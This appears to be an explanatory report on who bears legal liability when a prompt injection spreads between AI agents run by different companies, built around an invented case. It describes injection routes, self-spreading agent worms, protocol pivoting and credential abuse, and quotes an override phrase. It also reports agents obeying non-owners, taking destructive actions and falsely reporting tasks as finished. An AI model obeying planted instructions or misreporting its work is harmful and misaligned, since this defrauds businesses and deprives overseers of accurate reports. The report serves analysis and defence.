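# Who Is Responsible When Harm Spreads Between AI Agents Built by Different Companies

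## The companies, agents and legal terms involved

Liability for harm that spreads between AI agents is mostly a matter of private law, which determines which company must pay when an attack or fault that begins in one company's software causes loss at another. The question has become practical because businesses have begun to connect their agents to those of suppliers and customers, and the agents pass each other messages and tasks that no employee reads first. An attacker who takes over one company's agent can therefore harm another company that has never dealt with the attacker, and perhaps not with the first company either. Several firms will usually have played some part, and each will have contracts with only some of the others.

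### Agents and the protocols that connect them

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans steps, takes actions through tools, observes the results and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared the study for the Australian government. Ordinary software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and feeds the outcome back. A chatbot can draft a payment instruction for a person to send, but an agent with access to the payment system can send it itself.

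AI agents are not agents in the legal sense, which means people with authority to act on behalf of someone else. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a group of lawyers, officials and company representatives convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, starts from the premise that AI agents are not legal persons. Nobody can sue an AI agent, so liability has to fall on a person or company behind it.

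Agent protocols are shared technical standards that let agents connect to outside systems without companies having to write custom code for every connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a calendar or a customer database. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to other agents, including those built by other companies. Its first stable version came out in March 2026, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that now looks after both protocols. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to run a diagnostic scanner and look up the repair manual, and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent whether a part is in stock.

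*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes four objects in an A2A exchange. An agent card is a published file that identifies an agent and lists what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. One agent reads another's card and sends it a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier that moves through states such as working, completed or failed. Messages carry text, files or structured data between the two agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. Everything else about the other agent stays hidden, including its tools, memory, model and plan. This suits companies that would rather not show a supplier how their systems work, but it also means that a company whose agent receives a strange message cannot inspect the sending agent to find out why.

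It is unclear how many businesses connect their agents in this way. The Agentic AI Foundation says that more than 150 organisations support A2A and that it is in production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, found that as of mid-2026 few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, even internally. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the foundation has an interest in promoting A2A and most of its named examples are cloud platforms that support the protocol or phone assistants that hand work to apps. It is probably still uncommon for ordinary businesses to have their agents deal with each other unsupervised.

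### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent wrongly treats that text as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

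The weakness arises because a language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, so programmers who enforce that separation can prevent SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar. Developers can train a language model to give priority to the instruction, or label the CV as data, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. David C thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed, and advises designers to limit what an agent can do if an attack succeeds.

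If no company can stop every prompt injection, a successful attack does not by itself show that anyone was careless. But a company may still be careless if it lets an agent that reads strangers' messages move money.

A compromised agent is one that carries out an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical case within one organisation. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. If the same events were spread over several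 companies, they would be harder to investigate because each company would normally hold only its own logs.

### The parties and what each controls

Responsibility tends to follow control, so it helps to know who controls what. The table below condenses the IMDA group's working list of the parties in the supply chain and adds the counterparty and the attacker, which have no separate entries in that list.

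| Party | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier: provides the language model on which an agent runs | Training, safety testing and built-in limits on the model's output | How others adapt, instruct and use the model |
| Agent vendor: builds an agent and supplies it to others | The agent's design, standing instructions, choice of tools and security features | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the deployer's data |
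| Tool or plug-in publisher: makes a component that agents call | The component's code, security and access rules | When an agent calls the component, and for what purpose |
| Deployer: puts an agent to work in its own business | The agent's permissions, the points at which a person must approve, monitoring, and the choice of task | Flaws in the vendor's design, and failures in other firms' tools |
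| Counterparty: another company whose agent deals with the deployer's | Its own agent, and what that agent may do with incoming messages | The deployer's agent and everyone who supplied it |
| Attacker: plants the hostile instructions | The content and timing of the attack | The permissions that the companies gave their agents |

A single company can fill several of these roles. A retailer that builds its own purchasing agent is both vendor and deployer. To its supplier, the retailer is also the counterparty, and its agent is a counterparty agent.

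Members of the IMDA group disagreed about whether model suppliers or deployers should have the heavier duties. Some would require only general safeguards from suppliers, because a supplier cannot foresee every use of its model, and would expect more from the deployer, who knows the task. Others argued that suppliers should do more because they have the most control over how the model behaves. The group accepted that the answer would depend on the facts of each case.

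### The legal terms

A contract is an agreement whose terms the law will enforce. Under the rule of privity, generally only the parties to a contract can sue on it, so an outsider harmed when one party breaks the contract usually has no claim under it. Many business contracts contain a liability cap, which limits how much one party can recover from the other.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care where the law imposes a duty to take it, and a claimant can sue for it without a contract. The claimant must prove the duty, the breach, a loss that the breach caused, and a sufficiently close link between the breach and the loss, which depends largely on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that type of harm. These elements are broadly the same across common law countries. The economic loss rule, which matters a great deal between businesses, often bars negligence damages for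 purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof that it was careless. In product liability, the best-known form, the claimant has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. A core dispute in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) is whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or pay only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who see AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law.

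The remaining terms apply when more than one party is responsible for a loss. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* describes the two main regimes. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can make any responsible party pay the whole loss, but cannot collect more than that in total. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. According to LSD.law's dictionary entry *joint and several liability*, a party that has paid more than its share can bring a claim for contribution against the others.

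Joint and several liability and several liability differ in who bears the loss when one of the firms at fault cannot pay. Suppose two firms are 70% and 30% at fault for a loss of $100,000, and the first is bankrupt and has no money. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can collect all $100,000 from the second firm, which then has a $70,000 contribution claim against the bankrupt one. Under several liability, the second firm pays $30,000 and the claimant does not recover the other $70,000.

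### Three tiers of common rules

Companies can settle many of these questions beforehand, but only if the same rules bind them all. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents share.

In the first tier, singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, an insurer that runs its own claims-processing agents can change any of them, read all the logs and shut the whole system down. In the second tier, federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or rules set by an intermediary such as a marketplace. Each organisation governs its own agents but has no direct control over the others. In the third tier, the open environment, agents meet over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them. Companies there may adopt voluntary standards, but it is sensible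 to distrust an unknown agent at first.

The scheme is meant to prevent and contain failures. It does not specify who pays for them, but the tiers affect that question. In the first tier, every agent involved belongs to one company, though that company may still have claims against its suppliers. In the second, the shared rules can require common records and specify who bears which loss. In the third, a victim may have only the general law to support a claim against a company it has never heard of.

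### The running case

An invented incident illustrates these terms. Company A supplies a delivery-tracking agent. Company B, a retailer of photo gifts, runs a purchasing agent that exchanges messages with A's. Company C, which prints B's orders and stores customers' photographs, also has an agent. P, a small publisher, makes a plug-in for A's agent.

An attacker uses a fault in the plug-in to compromise A's agent. A's agent then uses A2A to send B's agent a message containing hidden instructions. B's agent pays a fraudster $900,000 and forwards the message to C's agent, which damages C's systems. C spends $600,000 on repairs. A private customer pays $1,500 to recover corrupted photographs. The three losses total $1,501,500.

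A and B have a contract with fees of $200,000 a year and a liability cap of one year's fees. B and C also have a contract, but A and C do not. P is insolvent, and nobody finds the attacker. The assumed shares of fault are 50% for A, 30% for B, 20% for P and nothing for C. In a real dispute the parties would argue at length over these percentages, but fixing them here makes the effect of each legal rule easy to see.

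Each loss raises a different difficulty. B has a contract with A, but its liability cap is less than a quarter of B's loss. C's loss began with A's agent, but C has no contract with A. The customer's loss is far smaller, but it is the only one borne by a private person, and product liability law often treats private persons differently from businesses. One company, which bears a fifth of the fault, cannot pay.

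The case also does not fit neatly into the Gradient Institute's tiers. Each pair of companies whose agents exchanged messages has a contract, which looks like a minimal version of federated governance, but no common rules bind all three. A and C relate to each other as companies in the open environment do, even though both do business with B.

### The order of the work, and the state of the case law

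Someone deciding who bears these losses would first establish how one company's compromised agent can corrupt another's, then trace the damage back from C's systems towards P's plug-in. The next step is to identify the company responsible for each agent's actions. It is worth testing the legal claims only after that. Contract comes first, because the parties may already have settled the matter there, followed by negligence and product liability for people the contracts leave out. Protocols, technical standards and regulations come next because they help show what each company should have done. The remaining steps are to divide the loss and find out who can pay. Companies that have not yet connected their agents can ask the same questions in advance and write the answers into their agreements.

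As of early December 2026, there was no known court ruling on harm passed from one company's AI agent to another's, though an unreported one may exist. Srinivasan, writing on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog in June 2026, treated such rulings as still to come. In her view, current liability rules assume a single AI system with an identifiable developer and fit badly when agents from three companies hand work to one another.

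Two court decisions come close to this subject. In *Quoine v B2C2*, which the IMDA paper discusses, a technical glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading firm's software to sell at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court let the trades stand in 2020. To decide whether the firm had known of the mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing the program. That software followed fixed rules, and the IMDA group left open whether the same reasoning would work for an AI agent, which may do things its programmer never considered. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports the second decision, in which a US appeals court held on 5 August 2026 that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its claim that Perplexity's AI agents had violated a federal computer-access statute by covertly entering customers' private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting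 for human users, and no second company's agent passed the harm along.

An OpenAI agent compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI startup. The incident could have led to a more relevant court case, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue.

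## How a compromised agent corrupts another company's agents

In the running case, the attacker's message led B's agent to pay a fraudster $900,000 and to forward the message to C's agent. A prompt injection that only triggers a fraudulent payment causes a loss at just one company. If the agent also copies the injection into its own output, the attack can reach companies that the attacker has never contacted, much as a computer worm spreads from one machine to the next.

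Researchers had built such a worm by March 2024, when the blog Schneier on Security (2024) described it. They wrote an email with hidden instructions, and an email assistant stored it in its database. When the assistant retrieved that email to help draft a reply, its language model (GPT-4 or Gemini Pro) followed the instructions and put private data into the reply. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply, and the cycle could start again. The paper *Prompt Infection* examined the idea later that year.

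An attack can cross from one company to another through messages, shared files, tools, or borrowed credentials. For liability, the most important fact about each route is which company could have blocked it.

### Messages and task results

In the running case, the attack travels by the most direct route, inside a message or task result that one agent sends another. Authentication does not help, because it only confirms that A's agent sent the message, which it did. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, makes a related point by comparing A2A to HTTPS, the protocol that protects web traffic. The standard may be sound, but security still depends on how well each company builds and manages its own end of the connection.

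An agent may check a request less strictly than outside input when the sender is a trusted part of the system. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from October, describes this risk in chains of agents studied by the security specialist Syed Anas Mohiuddin. A malicious instruction enters one component, which passes it to the next as an ordinary work request. Antipov advises developers to treat other agents' messages as untrusted input and to require separate authorisation for sensitive actions.

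Either A or B could have stopped the attack on this route. A delivery-tracking agent needs to send little more than an order number, a status and a date, so A could have restricted its agent to those fields, leaving almost no room for hidden instructions. B could have rejected anything outside those fields, or required an employee to approve large payments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) recommends a fixed structure for anything one agent passes to another, and human approval before an agent sends messages in bulk or overwrites shared files.

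B was better placed than A to prevent the payment, because only B decides what its agent may do with B's money, and an approval rule works no matter who sent the message. Unlike the approval rule, the fixed format limits messages to a short list of permitted fields, so the agents lose much of their ability to handle requests nobody planned for. That ability is part of why companies use language models for these exchanges.

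### Shared files and memory

An injection can also sit in a file until an agent opens it. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) reports an attack that Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated against Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The attacker hides instructions in a document where a human reader will not notice them. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new document, which can then spread the attack to the next user.

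Businesses routinely send each other Word documents, so this route needs no agent protocol or connection between the companies' systems. Copilot for Word is closer to an assistant than to an independent agent, because a person has to use the infected document at each step, which probably slows the spread.

The sender and the recipient can both screen documents for hidden text, and the recipient can keep outside documents away from its AI tools. But only Microsoft can change how Copilot handles what it reads, and iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack has survived a patch and a model upgrade. A customer of a widely used product can therefore argue that only the vendor could have removed the cause, although the vendor will answer that the customer chose to let the product read strangers' files.

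A hostile message can also persist in an agent's own memory. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and some can rewrite their own standing instructions. If an agent saves a copy of a hostile message, it may stay compromised after the company deletes the original. The deployer controls this risk because it decides which files the agent may edit and whether those files become part of the agent's instructions.

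### Tools and plug-ins

The attack in the running case began with a fault in P's plug-in, but some tools are malicious from the start. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes shadowing, in which a malicious tool's description interferes with an agent's legitimate work, and naming attacks, which exploit agents' trust in whatever tools a directory offers.

Others are legitimate products with a flaw. Antipov gives two examples in software that connects agents to tools over MCP. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox let attackers redirect the server to internal or outside addresses they chose. Google scored it 8 on a ten-point severity scale and has fixed it. The other, in the security company Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP, let attackers insert data into a query and scored 2.7. Antipov does not report that anyone used either flaw in a real attack.

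A fault in a tool can affect another company when the agent that uses the tool also talks to outside agents. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting", in which an attacker enters through one protocol and uses the trust between components to reach something available only through another. *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a May preprint that is probably the source of the October coverage, describes three scenarios. In the first, the attacker moves from a tool connection to the agents on the other side of an A2A link. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and gains access to tools. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes what the agent does over the other. The running case fits the first scenario if A's agent reached P's plug-in over MCP.

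P could have prevented this by fixing its plug-in. A could have chosen another plug-in, kept this one up to date, or limited what it could do to the agent. B and C could do nothing at this point. Because A2A hides an agent's tools, they may not have known the plug-in existed.

### Borrowed credentials

A compromised agent does not have to fool another company's agent if it can log in to that company's systems. It may hold a password or an access token, which lets software into an account. Antipov points out that MCP servers can store credentials and give access to internal services, so an attacker who controls one may get many credentials at once. OpenAI investigated its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face and found that they had used other organisations' publicly exposed credentials. Attackers also used stolen tokens in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach.

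The company that issues a credential can limit what it gives access to, make it expire quickly and cancel it when something looks wrong. The company that holds the credential can store it where an agent cannot read it. The victim may be either company or a third one, and to the victim the intrusion looks like a normal login.

Reid and colleagues warn that failures beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls can emerge between agents. That is true of repairs, since B cannot fix A's agent and A cannot limit what B's agent spends. But on most of these routes, at least two companies could have stopped the attack inside their own systems, so it is hard for any one of them to blame the whole loss on someone else.

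### How far injections spread in laboratory tests

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, provides the most detailed measurements. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. The researchers had a language model write candidate messages, measured how well each one spread, and had the model produce new versions of the best. Because the results describe attacks selected for success, an attacker's first attempt would probably do worse.

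In the first experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project. The researchers infected one and allowed it only to send messages to the others. It spread harmless ideas, such as devotion to whales, and harmful ones, such as the supremacy of AI over humans. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the AI supremacy message, while those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not. Fewer agents adopted any of the messages when the infected agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass the message to the rest. This arrangement is closer to the running case, where A's agent has no direct link to C's.

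The second experiment more closely resembles contact between separate companies' agents. Each agent had its own isolated computer and met one other agent at a time. After each session, the agent lost its record of the conversation and kept only its files. One of these, called the soul file, feeds into the agent's standing instructions whenever the agent restarts. The researchers followed some of the messages through up to ten hops, where each hop is one transfer from an infected agent to a new one.

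Four of the messages in this experiment each told agents to take a specific action: write an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, secretly alter code files, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After a small early drop, the infection rate stayed roughly constant from one hop to the next. Whether a message spread when two agents met depended heavily on where the spreading agent had stored it.

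| Spreading agent | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass the message on | Next agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, infected by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent with the message in its soul file | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent with the message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

About 88% of the later infected agents had the message in their soul file. An infection grows if each infected agent passes it to more than one other on average, so an agent needs to meet only two others at a rate of 55%, and six at 17%. In the table, the first hop succeeds 61% of the time and the second about 50%, averaged over the two kinds of later agent, so in a chain as short as the one from A to B to C, both hops would succeed roughly three times in ten.

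That figure is probably too high for ordinary business agents. The agents in the experiment started with almost nothing to do, could rewrite their own instructions, and could talk for ten turns or more. Infection rates fell when the researchers gave agents coding tasks, mostly because infected agents worked on those instead of passing the message on. Rates also fell when the researchers told agents they were on a social network, which made them more suspicious of what they read.

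An agent's susceptibility depended on its model, but a buyer could not easily predict how, and running on a leading model did not guarantee safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the message from its own soul file and warned the other agent about it. GPT-5.4 had resisted the AI supremacy message in the first experiment, but in the second it was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The simplest defence, a one-paragraph warning in the agent's soul file about self-spreading patterns of thought, worked best and almost eliminated infections. In many cases the warned agent got the infected one to rewrite its own soul file. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), the researchers then spent 15 rounds trying to evolve a message that would overcome the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the more than 150 candidates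 spread beyond one hop.

OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own models. GPT-Red is an internal OpenAI model trained to attack other models so that developers can fix the weaknesses it finds. In a test described in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI later gave a GPT-Red-style attacker the second goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. Cross dates the resulting discovery to 27 June 2026 and its publication to 25 September.

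In the simplest example, an email assistant's reply quoted an entire incoming email, including its hidden instructions. In another, an agent read a fake system warning, deleted a folder of reports, and copied the attack into a file. A third agent removed a security scan from a script for building software. The email and file examples used models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and an attack that led an agent through several messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, used GPT-5.5.

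All of this happened in simulated environments, and Cross notes that the published examples show one agent copying an injection, not a chain of agents passing it along. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes OpenAI's post, adds that OpenAI had seen no sign of such attacks in real incidents. The finding still adds to *Mind Viruses*, because the tasks were ordinary office work and the agents did not need an editable soul file to copy the attack.

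OpenAI now includes self-replication in the attacks it uses for training, and that kind of training can work well. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. A malicious message from another company's agent is an indirect injection, and OpenAI reports success rates above 97% at resisting those on several tests of web browsing and developer tools. The failure rate could still be a few percent, which is a lot if an attacker can send the same message to hundreds of companies.

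In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used a less controlled setting. In February 2026 they ran six agents on a private server, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat service, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The study describes eleven failures, including cases where agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions or passed unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not.

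The study was meant to show that a weakness exists, which takes only one success, so it does not give a rate of spread. The agents could use their tools without restriction, which a careful business would not allow, and people initiated most of their actions. In a legal dispute, the false reports may matter as much as the spread. If B's agent can report deleting a hostile message that is still there, B cannot rely on the agent's account to show that B contained the damage.

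### Evidence from public platforms and real companies

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the closest thing to a public test. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, though Papadopoulos and colleagues count only tens of thousands that interacted at its peak. *Mind Viruses* examined activity on the site and found several attempts to start a self-spreading message, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

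The researchers also built their own copy of Moltbook to test whether the risk applied to existing agent networks. The method that worked for direct messages failed there. Agents were more suspicious of posts, unrelated posts diluted the message, and agents that reposted it weakened it further. The researchers got moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, and only by adding conventional malware. The message led the agent to run a script that overwrote its soul file. Two companies whose agents exchange private messages every day lack some of these defences, because the agents expect the messages and there is little other content to dilute an attack.

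No publicly known prompt injection has passed from one company's agent to another's and caused a loss. The nearest examples are flaws that researchers found in commercial products. Cross reports that the security firm Zenity Labs showed how an attacker could use a poisoned sales enquiry form to take over agents on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and steal customer records. Salesforce had fixed the flaws by 19 August 2026, and Zenity published them in September. That attack goes from an outsider to one company's agent, which is only the first step of the running case. The Hugging Face and Salesloft Drift breaches harmed real companies, but the intruders did not get in by using one company's agent to persuade another's.

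The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Few businesses connect their agents to other companies' agents yet, and the logs of a company that suffered such an attack might show only a normal-looking message from a trusted partner. The company would also have little reason to publish what it found.

### Foreseeability and cheap precautions

In a negligence claim, this evidence bears on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that a compromised agent could infect others, and whether it could have prevented this at low cost. A company can only be expected to act on what it could have known at the time. A general warning was available from March 2024. By August 2026 there were measured infection rates and a tested defence, so a company that connected its agents after that would find it hard to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI knew in June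 what its customers could not learn until late September, so its position is different from theirs.

A defendant could cite the same research, because Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited threat, and they found none spreading well in the wild. But one of their reasons for calling the threat limited is weaker when the agents belong to different companies. They argue that an attacker often does not need a self-spreading message, because compromising one agent in a team usually gives access to the machine they all share. Separate companies do not share a machine, so an attacker who wants to reach C may have no way in except through B's agent.

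The one-paragraph warning seems an ideal low-cost precaution, and in the running case it would help C more than B. It covers messages that try to spread themselves, so it might well have stopped B's agent from forwarding the message to C. That supports C's claim against B for its $600,000 repair bill. B could reply that C should have given its own agent the same warning, although the running case assumes that C was not at fault.

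There is much less reason to think the warning would have stopped the $900,000 payment, because a fraudulent invoice can work without spreading. The obvious precaution against that loss was to have an employee approve large payments. This takes more work than adding a paragraph of text, since someone has to read the requests, but a retailer could set the threshold high enough that few orders would need approval.

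The warning might not have protected A either. The attacker got into A's agent through a software fault in P's plug-in, and the experiment with the malicious script suggests that an attacker who can run code may be able to overwrite the agent's instructions, including any warning in them. A claim against A would have to rest on how A chose and restricted the plug-in, and on why a delivery-tracking agent could send free text to its customers' agents.

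## Tracing the harm back to its source

Before anyone can argue about A's choice of plug-in or B's payment controls, someone has to show that A's message led to B's payment and C's damage. C will notice damaged systems and B will notice the missing $900,000, but A may notice nothing. Investigators start from the losses and work backwards, and their first job is to preserve the evidence.

### Preserving the evidence

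A compromised agent keeps changing the evidence while it runs. It may overwrite its memory, edit its own instructions, or replace a long conversation with a summary. The company should therefore suspend the agent, cut its access to other systems, and copy everything before anyone starts repairs. But C wants its systems back quickly, and in restoring them it may wipe the best evidence of what happened.

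Reid and colleagues recommend logs that capture each agent's actions, the messages it exchanged, its changes of state, its intermediate outputs and the relevant context. They also recommend a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, because a log entry that names only "the purchasing agent" doesn't show which of twenty copies acted. Investigators will also want the agent's memory files and standing instructions, the full prompts, the model version and settings, the version of every tool, and the permissions the agent had at the time. The model version is easy to forget, but a supplier can update or withdraw a model it hosts, and then nobody can repeat the events on the same one. Suppliers may also hold copies of prompts and outputs, often for a limited time, so investigators should request them early.

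Investigators should also record each copied file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must generally keep the relevant records, and a court can penalise it for losing them.

An agent's account is a poor substitute for any of this, because Shapira and colleagues saw agents give false reports. The bank's record of B's payment is much better evidence than the explanation B's agent gives.

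### Following the handoffs backwards

The investigator next looks for the first abnormal act in each company's systems, which usually comes before the visible loss. B's agent, for example, may have done something odd several minutes before the payment, such as writing an unfamiliar note to its memory. Knowing when that act happened narrows the search, because its cause must have come earlier.

From there the investigator follows each handoff back to the agent that made it. C's logs record a message from B's agent shortly before the damage. B's logs record an earlier message from A's agent, and A's logs record a call to P's plug-in. Clocks at different companies may differ by more than the few seconds an agent needs to act, so matching records by A2A task identifier is safer than matching them by time.

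At each handoff, the investigator compares what the agent received with what it sent. If the hidden instructions in B's message to C match those in A's message to B word for word, B's agent almost certainly copied them. The evidence is weaker if B's agent reworded them. If nothing in A's message resembles them, the attack may have entered through B's own email, or B's agent may have had them in its memory for weeks.

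### Testing whether the message caused the payment

B's agent paid the fraudster after reading A's message, but it might have paid anyway, for instance if a fake invoice had also arrived by email. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript is not enough to tell a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. They propose restoring the agent to its state at the relevant moment, changing only the suspect part of what it sees, and letting it continue.

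For B, this would mean running an isolated copy of the agent, connected to a dummy payment system, from the moment before A's message arrived. The copy receives the message in some runs but not in others. Each run has to start before the agent saved the hidden instructions in its memory.

A single replay is weak evidence because language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same agent can respond differently to the same input. If the replayed agent does not pay, the message may still have caused the real payment. Investigators therefore need many runs with the message and many without it. Suppose B's agent pays in 15 of 20 runs with the message and 3 of 20 without it. Assuming the message never prevents a payment, about 12 of the 15 payments, or 80%, would not have happened without it. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so 80% might well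 be enough, although 20 runs leave a wide margin of error. If the agent paid in 12 of the 20 runs without the message, the figure would fall to 20%, and B should look for another cause.

The unchanged runs also show how often an agent acts differently simply because it gets a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored failed runs of simulated retail back-office agents to a randomly chosen step and repeated the original action. The agents then succeeded 27.7% of the time. In one configuration in *MASIF* (2026), 42.1% of failed runs on maths problems succeeded when replayed unchanged. An investigator who removed one message and saw one good run could therefore easily be wrong to blame that message.

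Restoring the original state is also difficult, even without a language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored copies of each state and continued them with a fixed script. The copies always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and all 24 matched once the researchers restored it. Five replays that agree may therefore all be wrong in the same way, so investigators should check them against the original log.

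Some mismatches between a replay and the original run do not matter. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated world of everyday apps. When they required the printed output, database changes and final verdict all to match, they reproduced 42 runs, or 68 if they reset the random numbers before each interaction. When they ignored the printed output, they reproduced 66 and 70 runs respectively, because most of the mismatches were in the expiry text of login tokens. But they also found two reconstructions that matched on every output and database row they had checked, yet stored different data after an identical password-reset request. An opposing expert witness could therefore dispute a replay even if it matched on everything that was checked.

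Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge that exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on its supplier's servers. B would then have to rely on comparing rates, which works only if the supplier still offers the same model.

### The broken attribution chain

Tracing the harm is much easier for someone who can read every company's records, but in the running case nobody can. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain, in which agents from different organisations interact but nobody can link the organisations' records. The table lists the records each company would probably hold.

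| Company | Records | What they can help to show |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plug-in version and calls; its agent's instructions and memory; the message to B | How the attacker got in, and what A's agent sent |
| B | The message from A; its agent's prompts, memory and model version; payment records; the message to C | What B's agent received, why the payment went through, and what the agent passed on |
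| C | The message from B; its agent's actions; backups; repair invoices | What damaged the systems and photographs, and the cost of repair |
| P | Plug-in code, release history and fault reports, if these survive the insolvency | When the fault appeared, and when P knew about it |

C is in the worst position of the three. It can show that B's agent sent the harmful message, but not that the attack began at A, and it has no contract entitling it to A's logs. B can show what it received from A, but not how the attacker got into A's agent. A bears half the fault and holds most of the evidence about its own mistakes. Courts can order disclosure, and EU product liability law has its own rules for this, but A may have routinely deleted its logs by then.

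Reid and colleagues propose that companies build a joint audit system before anything goes wrong. Each company keeps the log of its own agents, a shared identity system links every agent to a company that others can verify, and signatures make later changes detectable.

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. If A signs its log segment, A cannot plausibly deny later that the record is its own. The record could still be false, because A could sign a false entry, and an attacker who controlled A's agent might be able to use the key too. It would help if B also signed a receipt for each message that included the message's hash. Both companies would then have matching evidence of what passed between them, although neither record would show what happened inside the other company.

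A tamper-evident log shows whether an entry has been changed after it was written. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A company that holds the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain, so the other participants need to keep a recent hash from the log. The log cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded.

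Origin tags record where a piece of data came from. Reid and colleagues show why tags could help, using an incident from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it. A tag showing who created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real list. In the running case, a tag could show that the payment instruction in B's system came from A's message and not from a B employee. It would not show that the instruction caused the agent to pay. Ordinary software has to attach the tags, because a language model may drop or change them when it rewrites text.

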